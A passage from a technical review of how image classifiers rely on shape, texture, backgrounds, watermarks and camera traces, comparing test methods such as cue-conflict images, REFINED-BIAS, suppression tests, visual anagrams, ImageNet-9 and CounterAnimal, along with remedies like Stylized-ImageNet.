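Kim and colleagues argue that style transfer is unreliable at combining a shape and a texture in the same pixels. They compared which categories networks classified well in conflict images, in silhouettes (which show only the outline of the whole object) and in edge drawings (which also show local contours). The categories that networks classified well in conflict images tended to be the ones they classified well in edge drawings rather than in silhouettes, which suggests that conflict images don't preserve the whole shape. Accuracy on the textures also correlated with accuracy on the shape-only pictures, so the textures evidently contained some shape.

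The method also does not control for the relative strength of the two cues. For example, in one image of a keyboard with elephant texture, the keyboard is no longer recognisable. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network (CNN) gathers evidence from every position in the image, so it receives more evidence for the texture than for the shape.

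Doshi and colleagues tested how much the background matters by using a version of the conflict images, from *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, that has texture only inside the object. Across 86 networks, the corrected score rose consistently and substantially, although the shapes were the same. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the one that training on stylised pictures produces on the standard images. A team could therefore mistake an effect of the test images for an effect of training. However, some of the increase may come from the clearer outline that an object has on a blank background.

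People also struggle with the original images. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in each image, the participants named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Someone who cannot identify a texture has little choice but to answer by shape, so the human shape-bias score of 96% is probably partly due to unrecognisable textures.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, puts one cue in each image. It uses 20 ImageNet categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as clocks, hourglasses and iPods, and ten with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. To make a shape image, the researchers isolate the object, blur its interior to remove surface detail and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearrange them. They collected 300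 photographs per category, or 6,000 in total, and removed faulty images by hand.

| | Conflict images, shape | Conflict images, texture | REFINED-BIAS, shape | REFINED-BIAS, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Human agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Average CNN accuracy, all labels permitted | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much several raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A value of 0.29 means people often gave different names to the same texture. The comparison slightly favors REFINED-BIAS over the old images, because its 66 raters had to name only one cue per image.

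The new images are easier partly because of the choice of categories. When the researchers repeated their analysis on categories without a distinctive shape or surface, most of the expected differences between training methods disappeared. The shape and texture categories also differ, so the preference figure compares, for example, how well a network recognises clocks from their contours with how well it recognises strawberries from their surface. No image has conflicting shape and texture cues, so the test cannot show which cue a network would follow if they conflicted.

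### Where the old score misleads

Kim and colleagues ran both tests on 32 versions of ResNet-50, all with the same architecture but with different training. Four of them show how far the results can diverge:

| Training | Old shape-bias score | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, very small alterations | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
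| Adversarial, large alterations | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Long training on mixed and partly erased images | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Strong adversarial training more than tripled the old score, but the network became worse at recognising shapes. It lost less texture sensitivity than shape sensitivity, so a collapse in texture recognition alone does not explain the higher score. The network probably treats texture in a stylised image differently from texture in a rearranged patch. By contrast, the last network recognised both shape and texture much better than the standard one, yet the old score fell slightly.

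*Quantisation*, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation, gives a similar result. As the researchers reduced several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, ImageNet accuracy and both sensitivities fell, but the old score rose. An engineer looking only at that score would conclude that compression had made the networks more human-like.

These cases show that the two tests disagree, but they don't prove that the new one is right. The researchers validated the new test partly by checking that it matched their expectations that methods meant to promote shape would raise shape preference and that adversarial training would not. Someone who believes that adversarial training does make networks use shape would not accept the second half of that check. The fall in plain recognition is better evidence because it doesn't depend on those expectations.

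### Preference in a conflict and reliance on a cue

When an image's shape and texture suggest different classes, a network can classify it by texture because the texture is conspicuous, even if the network could do without that texture in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. This tests *cue reliance*, how much accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue.

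They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 × 6 grid, so that each piece is about 37 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image.
- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- **Colour:** convert the image to greyscale.

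Twenty people did the same task. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names, which avoids the shape-like icons of the original experiment. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. The results below are accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
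|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 28% is hard to reconcile with a network that classifies mainly by fine texture, because shuffling leaves the inside of each piece untouched and so preserves nearly all of the fur or skin. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs rely mostly on local shape, meaning the contours and parts of an object, and have no inherent bias towards texture. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% of the classes lost more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the filter. The classes that lost unusually little accuracy from shuffling included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, as expected for objects with distinctive surfaces.

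The researchers also weakened two cues at once on several sets of ordinary photographs. Accuracy was highest when they left shape intact, lower when they left texture intact, and close to zero when they left colour intact.

Some of these choices change the numbers more than the conclusion. The researchers picked photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently, so the set is easier than a random sample. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 50%. Accepting the most probable category instead raises the 28% to 36%, which is still the lowest figure for that network.

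Shuffling is a more serious problem. It introduces straight seams and false corners that no photograph contains, which may cause the network to fail. Modern training often includes images with missing or pasted rectangles, which look somewhat like shuffled ones, so the improvement from 28% to 62% may partly reflect familiarity. The 6 × 6 shuffle also breaks up the whole object more thoroughly than the 3 × 3 shuffle, so the drop from 83% to 28% isn't purely an effect of local shape.

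The alterations also differed in strength. By the researchers' own image measurements, a 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture information. They chose the filter because stronger smoothing also damages shape. A box blur, for example, left 19% of the texture but only 36% of the shape.

### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to the comparison by Burgert's group. They argue that a network that relies on both cues equally will still lose more accuracy from shuffling if shuffling removes more of the information any viewer would need to recognise the object. They also show that simple image measurements cannot correct for this. For example, moving a photograph of a cat sideways by five pixels sharply reduces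 the measured shape information, even though the cat is still easy to recognise.

Their *Semantic Degradation Index* estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. The calculation has three steps:

1. Turn each image into a long list of numbers with wavelets, which record how much detail the image has at different scales, orientations and positions. These features are handcrafted: the researchers specified them in advance and no network learned them.
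2. Using only the clean images, find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories. A standard method, linear discriminant analysis, gives at most 15 of them.
3. Place the clean and altered images in this same 15-dimensional space and measure the separation in each set.

The measure of separation is

J = S_B / S_W,

where *S_B* is the spread between categories and *S_W* the spread within them. To get *S_B*, take the squared distance from each category's average to the overall average, multiply it by the number of images in the category, and add up the results. *S_W* is the sum of the squared distances from each image to its own category's average. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The index is then

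SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean.

The index is zero when the alteration leaves the categories as separate as before. If *J* were, for example, 4 for the clean images and 1 for blurred ones, the index would be 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues applied Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion to weaken shape. Grid distortion stretches and bends the image but, unlike shuffling, leaves no seams. They varied the strength of both and compared accuracy at settings where the index had similar values. All five CNNs, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost more of their accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert's group found.

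Matching is probably not the whole reason for the reversal, because the alterations changed too. At one fixed pair of settings, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The exception was EfficientNet, which kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion. Isolating the effect of matching would require calculating the index for the original shuffle and bilateral filter and comparing the results.

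The index also depends on handcrafted features that record where detail lies in the image, so bending a contour may change them greatly even when the object remains easy to recognise. The index would then overstate the damage from distortion, and "matched" distortion would be the milder of the two treatments. That error would favour Jiang and colleagues' result. They found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but changing the measure does not remove a weakness in the features. Having people classify the matched images would be a useful check, since equally damaged images should be about equally hard for someone who can use either cue.

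The researchers also fitted and calculated the index on the same 800 images, after reducing the features to as many as 512 dimensions. With so few images per dimension, the fit can separate the clean categories partly by chance. Any alteration would disturb that chance separation, whether or not it removed real information about the category. Blur also softens contours, so it doesn't change texture alone. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models, images and features they tested.

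The claim that CNNs are biased towards texture therefore holds in its original, narrow sense. Standard ImageNet CNNs usually follow texture rather than shape when style transfer makes the two conflict. They may still need shape, and the shuffling results suggest that a standard ResNet-50 does. Which cue they rely on *more* is unsettled, because the answer has changed with the method used to remove each cue. There may be no general answer, because shape and texture both include fine local detail. Blurring an image, for example, removes short pieces of contour as well as stripes of fur.

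### The arrangement of parts

A network could recognise an elephant by finding a trunk, a large ear and a thick leg anywhere in the picture. It would do well on contour drawings and badly on finely shuffled photographs, as would a network that recognised how the parts fit together. Shuffling larger pieces comes closer to testing arrangement because it leaves whole parts intact, but a network may also lose accuracy because of the seams between the pieces.

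Doshi and colleagues use *visual anagrams* to test whether models are sensitive to arrangement. These are pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces in different positions. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Because the pieces are the same, a classifier that only counts local features inside them has no basis for labeling the two pictures differently.

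The pictures come from a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The researchers give the model two prompts, one for each animal. At each step, the model uses the first prompt to estimate the noise in the image and the second to estimate the noise in a rearranged copy. The program puts the second estimate back in the original order, combines it with the first and updates the image. After many steps, the same pieces show one animal in the original arrangement and the other when rearranged. All the prompts ask for a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so that neither animal has its own fur or skin.

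The test set has 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both answers right / all pairs.

Random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A pair counts only if both answers are correct, so a network that answered "wolf" whenever it saw certain pieces would get one picture in such a pair right and still score zero.

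Networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet had very different Configural Shape Scores. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels had 76.4% accuracy and scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, had 75.0% accuracy and scored 77.8%. A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The highest-scoring models, all transformers, approached the human level.

Training on stylised images, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all raise the shape-bias score, but they did little or nothing to raise the Configural Shape Score. A network can evidently stop following texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the Configural Shape Score and the corrected shape-bias score was 0.64, so either score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

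Doshi and colleagues used BagNets to test whether a network could solve the anagrams using only the joins, where different pieces now touch. Each BagNet unit takes input from a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, which can span a join but not the whole animal. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so a solution from fine detail at the joins is unlikely. The result does not exclude a solution that uses larger areas around the joins, and the BagNets were also weaker classifiers in general.

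A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and exchanges information between them through a mechanism called attention. The researchers tested this exchange in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. When they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with patches within one or two steps, the score fell sharply. When they blocked only the nearby patches, it barely changed. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which scored lower, depended less on distant patches.

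They also compared how similarly a network represents different pictures. In its last layers, EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model trained on images and captions, represented two wolves made of different pieces more similarly than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In ResNet-50, the representations of the wolf and elephant made of the same pieces stayed more similar through the last layer.

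A network may still score low for reasons other than failing to use arrangement. If a network's two answers on a pair were independent, a score of 16.7% would correspond to recognising about 41% of the single pictures, and 77.8% to about 88%. Some of the gap between models could therefore come from how well each recognises black paintings of animals. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram pictures, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

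Small differences between individual models may also be due to chance, because a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points when it is based on 72 pairs. A set of 1,440 pairs reduces the margin to about three points, and its scores correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. However, the larger set comes from the same procedure, so it cannot show whether the ranking would hold for photographs, vehicles or furniture.

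### Choosing a measure

| Question about the network | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue does it follow when shape and texture disagree? | Shape-bias score, with cue accuracy | The two cues are unequal in strength, and some are unrecognisable |
| How well does it recognise each cue alone? | Shape and texture sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS (Kim and colleagues) | Only 20 categories, with different ones for each cue |
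| How much accuracy does it lose on ordinary photographs when a cue is weak? | Suppression test (Burgert and colleagues) | Seams and other side effects of the alteration |
| Does it rely more on texture than on shape? | Suppression at equal values of the Semantic Degradation Index (Jiang and colleagues) | Handcrafted features may misjudge the damage |
| Does it use the arrangement of parts? | Configural Shape Score on visual anagrams (Doshi and colleagues) | Nine kinds of animal in one painted style |

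## Measuring reliance on backgrounds and other cues

Unlike texture, a background or a watermark mostly has pixels of its own, so a tester can edit it and leave the object nearly as it was. The procedure is much the same for any such cue:

1. Name the suspected cue and the intended feature, for example the grass and the cow.
2. Make test images without the cue, images with only the cue, and images that take the cue from another class.
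3. Make control images with the same kind of editing, but with a cue that still agrees with the label.
4. Compare accuracy between sets that differ only in the cue.

A model that is highly accurate when shown only the cue can use that cue, and swapping the cue shows whether the model still uses it when the object is also visible.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, applied this procedure to backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 450 test images each. An algorithm called GrabCut separated the objects from their backgrounds, and the researchers removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. The most useful of the resulting sets are:

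| Set | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of the background | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

The main measure is the *background gap*:

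background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

For two ResNet-50 networks, the results were:

| Training data | Original | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The first network loses 13.9 points between the original images and Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class. Much of that loss probably comes from rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting. The network loses another 6.0 points on Mixed-Rand, for a total of 19.9, and only these 6.0 points measure the effect of a background from the wrong class.

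The two networks are almost equally accurate on the original images, but one's gap is more than twice the other's. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet helps. Dividing the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it. A network trained on random backgrounds had almost no gap, which is some evidence that the measure works as intended.

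For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class, but this figure comes from a search for the worst case. The most effective insect background caused this error on up to 52% of the other objects, and most backgrounds caused it far less often. The paper also reports that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of images. It counted an image if the network was right on the original and wrong on Mixed-Rand, so this figure includes failures caused by the editing.

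Background-only images can also leak information about the object. A network trained only on objects against plain black still scored about 23% on background-only images, when guessing would give 11%. It had apparently learned to use the size of the rectangle covering the object. Filling the rectangle with a generative model could be worse, because the model might put an insect in the gap in a flower.

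### Usual and unusual backgrounds for CLIP

Tests based on ImageNet may miss the shortcuts of CLIP models, which are trained on different data. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces CounterAnimal, a test set of unedited photographs, which avoids cut-out artefacts.

They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs per animal from the wildlife-observation site iNaturalist, removed unclear images, and labelled each background by hand as, for example, snow, grass, water or sky. They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group.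 For polar bears, the model's accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison did worse on the hard group:

| CLIP model | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to build the set) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
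| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered for quality) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data reduce reliance on backgrounds, but that more data alone does not reliably do so. The benefit of size looks smaller if we compare error rates. Larger models make fewer errors on both groups, but in every row of the table, the error rate on the hard group, where backgrounds are unusual, is still 1.7 to 1.9 times the rate on the easy group.

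Wang and colleagues also report that ordinary ImageNet models had smaller drops than CLIP. This comparison favours the ImageNet models, because the researchers chose the animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed. A test set built from an ImageNet model's failures might reverse the result. They chose this design deliberately because they argue that the older test sets have the opposite bias.

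The groups can also differ in more than their backgrounds. Accuracy on vultures was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees, but a flying vulture has its wings spread, and a perched one may be partly hidden by branches. Two later papers support this objection. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) retested the CLIP models with OCCAM, a method that masks out the background before classifying the object. The drop in accuracy between groups was about 10 points for one strong model and 6 for another, with or without the mask, so background alone cannot explain it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors largely to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture, and confusion between similar species. It proposes a replacement, COVAR, that varies these factors systematically.

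CounterAnimal shows that CLIP models do worse on certain photographs, but its drops in accuracy do not measure background reliance alone. A useful control is to show the same objects on neutral backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of objects in unlikely settings, uses plain black, plain white and random noise with a mix of fine and coarse detail similar to that of natural images. If objects from the hard group are still harder to recognise on these backgrounds, the setting is not the only cause.

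### Cues that nobody suspected

All these tests require the cue to be specified in advance. Training data alone cannot identify which cues are shortcuts because, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out, it does not determine which features are stable. Finding an unknown shortcut therefore requires outside information, often from a person looking at images.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found a shortcut in ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of the training photographs of cardboard boxes have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, but none of the validation ones do. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% across all classes. *Saliency maps*, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction, highlighted the watermark.

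The researchers then tested this suspicion by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. The ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, even though the watermark used different characters from those in the training images. Its accuracy over all classes fell by 26.7 points. The rise is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall, because a watermark across the centre also hides part of the object, which could itself lower accuracy. The average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so the model probably chose other classes in many of the new errors.

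CLIP models had the same weakness to a lesser degree, with rises of 12 to 16 points on cartons. LAION also contains watermarked pictures of cartons. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference between 12 and 16 points is two images.

Software can narrow down what a person has to inspect. *From What to How* (2025) searches CLIP for internal components that contribute far more than expected to confident predictions of a class, and a person then examines what each one responds to. This process found more than 220 failure cases. Some were visual shortcuts, but others came from writing in the image, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", or ambiguous labels such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

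### Locating a shortcut within images

A tester who knows that a model relies on some attribute may still not know where in the image the evidence for it is. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, locate it by comparing the model under audit with two others. Both of these train on data in which the label and the attribute are unrelated, or nearly so. The *reference model* predicts the label and the *attribute model* predicts the attribute, such as the background. The method then works as follows:

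1. Make a saliency map for each model on the same image, divide it into a grid, and rank the cells by their average value.
2. Use linear regression to remove whatever the reference model's ranks can predict from the ranks of the other two models.
3. Standardise the two sets of remainders and multiply them cell by cell. If *z*₁ᵢ and *z*₂ᵢ are the values for cell *i*, its contribution is cᵢ = z₁ᵢz₂ᵢ. The positive contributions form the *shortcut map*.
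4. Repeat the calculation with the reference and attribute models exchanged, which gives a *task map*.
5. Sort the pairs of maps into a few recurring patterns, the *shortcut groups*.

Adding the contributions from step 3 and dividing by the number of cells minus one gives the correlation between the two sets of remainders. A high correlation means that, after accounting for the reference model, the audited model and the attribute model emphasise similar places.

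In one experiment, the researchers trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, using a training set in which most blond people were women. The task maps centred on the hair, and the shortcut maps centred on lower regions such as clothing. In one group, nine of the ten most typical images showed men and eight showed blond people, and the model got nine of the ten wrong. Across five data sets, the 20% of test images rated riskiest based on the groups contained well over 20% of the errors.

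An auditor can use these groups to find images worth inspecting, but the maps do not prove what caused a prediction. Two negative remainders have a positive product, so the shortcut map can highlight a region that both models rank lower than expected. The researchers therefore checked the maps by covering an eighth of each image. On Waterbirds, a vision transformer's accuracy fell by 18.5 points when they covered the regions from the task map and by 2.6 points when they covered random regions. It rose by 1.1 points when they covered the regions from the shortcut map.

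The check was less successful on microscope images of tissue, where the attribute was the hospital. Covering the supposed shortcut regions increased the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 8 to 10 points. Achara and colleagues suggest that staining and scanner differences extend over the whole image, so there may be no single region to cover. The tester must also name the attribute in advance. For unknown shortcuts, Achara and colleagues recommend first using other software to find clusters of errors that suggest candidates.

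### Traces of the camera

Some cues are nearly invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels, including traces of JPEG compression, resizing, camera model and exposure. These traces can predict what a photograph shows. For example, among the LAION images that include camera data, pictures of football tend to have been taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

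The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal features of vision networks and could often recover how an image had been processed or what type of camera took it. They then used a swap test to check whether these traces affect recognition, which the first result does not show. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled each test image according to the most similar stored images. In one condition, the stored images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and all the others had a different compression. The other condition reversed this. The objects were the same in both conditions, so if the accuracies were, say, 78% and 72%, compression would account for the difference of six percentage points.

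To find the cause, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training images in 22 ways. They assigned one of these to each class and varied how often an image received its class's compression. When class and compression were uncorrelated, a ResNet-50's features predicted the compression at close to chance. As the correlation increased, the features predicted the compression more accurately and the effect in the swap test grew. Accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same class-specific compression as the training data.

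The natural correlations in ImageNet are much weaker than the strongest of these. However, networks trained on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images also showed larger effects when camera settings were more closely related to the caption's subject.

### Telling a failure from a shortcut

A model that fails when a cue changes has not necessarily followed the cue. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, separate the two in robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. During training, each of two tasks always comes with its own visual cue, such as a camera angle. The test then crosses them, so that the instruction for one task comes with the cue for the other. The *shortcut rate* is

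shortcut rate = crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the cue's task / all crossed episodes.

In the simulated test, an episode counts as a shortcut if the gripper is nearer the wrong bowl when it first closes. The physical test used cups whose colour, together with the background, had indicated where to put them.

| Test | Model | Success, usual pairing | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate |
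|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, camera angle | π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Simulation, camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Physical robot, colour and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Physical robot, colour and background | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

In the simulation, π₀ and SmolVLA both fail at least 90% of the crossed episodes, but π₀ nearly always does the wrong task, while SmolVLA never goes to the wrong bowl. Success rates alone would not show that the two models need different remedies. SmolVLA-V1 differs from SmolVLA in its vision-language component, so the training data alone does not determine how strongly a model follows a shortcut. The physical test had only 40 crossed episodes per model, so the 27.5% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

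The same count would work for image classifiers. On Mixed-Next, a tester could report how often a network predicts the background's class, as well as how often it is wrong.

### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues call this the Whac-A-Mole problem and introduce UrbanCars, a data set for studying it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the second object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images, or 20 of 8,000.

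Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, would mostly reflect the images in which both cues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore measure how far accuracy falls, relative to a training-weighted average, when the background misleads, when the object misleads, and when both do. As an illustration, suppose that a model scores 98% when both cues agree with the car, 85% when only the background misleads, 80% when only the object does, and 50% when both do. Its weighted average is

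0.9025 × 98 + 0.0475 × 85 + 0.0475 × 80 + 0.0025 × 50 = 96.4%.

The three gaps are then 11.4, 16.4 and 46.4 points. The last is much larger than the sum of the other two, so testing each cue separately would badly underestimate the risk.

Li and colleagues report that many existing remedies, including methods designed specifically against shortcuts, reduced one gap while increasing another. Their ImageNet results include a less clear example. Training on stylised images, which weakens the texture cue, increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 40 to 52 points. But that is a difference of six photographs, and the overall accuracy loss from the watermark fell from 26.7 to 17.3 points.

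Shortcuts do not always trade off in this way. *MiMu* (2025) hypothesizes that a model may rely less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is also present. Stojnić and colleagues found that reducing a network's sensitivity to JPEG compression also reduced its sensitivity to other processing and camera traces. This is probably because those traces share the same fine pixel patterns, whereas a cow and a country road share few visual features.

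Anyone testing a remedy should measure a model's reliance on the cues it does not target as well as those it does, before and after applying it. Even a model that passes all of these tests may rely on a cue that nobody has named. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual evaluations confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, but not that it uses the intended features.

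## Changing the training images

Editing the training images can discourage a shortcut by making it less predictive or harder to extract, while keeping the intended feature usable. For example, pasting cows onto random backgrounds makes grass less predictive of "cow". Washing out the colour of the grass makes it harder to extract, though it remains just as predictive.

In the worked example with cows and camels, the first gradient was 2.0 for the ground and 0.45 for the outline. With random backgrounds, the ground would match the label in half of the images, and its gradient would be ½ × 5 × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0. If washing out the colour instead shrank the ground input from 5 to 0.5, its gradient would be ½ × 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.2, less than the outline's. The model would then learn the outline first, but it would later use the ground too, because the ground would still carry information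 about the label.

An edit can also hide the intended feature, as happened when Park and colleagues degraded whole images, so the edit has to disrupt the shortcut more than it disrupts the intended feature.

The approach also works only if a network can learn the intended feature once the images favour it. This seems to be true for shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

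### Replacing texture with paint

Geirhos and colleagues made a data set called *Stylized-ImageNet* using a program that gives each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. Each image keeps its original label. A lemur is still recognisable by its outline, but brushwork unrelated to lemurs replaces the texture of its fur.

The program uses a fast form of style transfer called AdaIN, short for adaptive instance normalisation. Like the slower method behind the cue-conflict images, it works on a network's filter maps. If *x* is one filter's map for the photograph and *y* is the same filter's map for the painting, then

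AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y),

where *μ* is the average of a map and *σ* its standard deviation. The photograph's map keeps its layout but takes on the average and spread of the painting's. A second network then turns the adjusted maps back into an image. This needs only one pass per photograph, so it is practical for more than a million of them. Using a different method from the one behind the test images also makes it less likely that a network scores well just because it has got used to one method's artefacts. The two methods are still closely related, so this precaution only goes so far.

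To check that repainting the images had removed the local evidence, Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets, which can only combine evidence from small patches. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the true class is among the network's five most probable classes.

| Network | ImageNet, tested on ImageNet | ImageNet, tested on stylised | Stylised, tested on stylised | Stylised, tested on ImageNet |
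|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A model that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels reaches 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on stylised ones. Guessing would give 0.5%, so stylising the images did not remove all local evidence. The remaining evidence may be short pieces of contour. ResNet-50 loses much less accuracy because it can use larger structures.

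The results in the last column do not come from stylised training alone. ResNet-50 reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training on them, but all the stylised networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues used these weights because they gave better results than starting from scratch.

Training on stylised images alone raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score from 22% to 81% but greatly lowered its accuracy on ordinary images, so the researchers tried mixing the two data sets. In the next table, the detection score measures how well a model that starts from the trained network finds and outlines objects in Pascal VOC photographs. Corruption error measures mistakes on images damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and the like, so lower is better.

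| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Detection | Average corruption error | Gaussian noise error | Defocus blur error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Stylised | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |

The version with the best accuracy and detection is not the most robust. Mixed training cut the corruption error by 7.4 points, but the final round of training on ordinary photographs added 4.5 of them back. The 81% shape-bias score belongs to the network with 60.18% accuracy, not the one with 76.72%.

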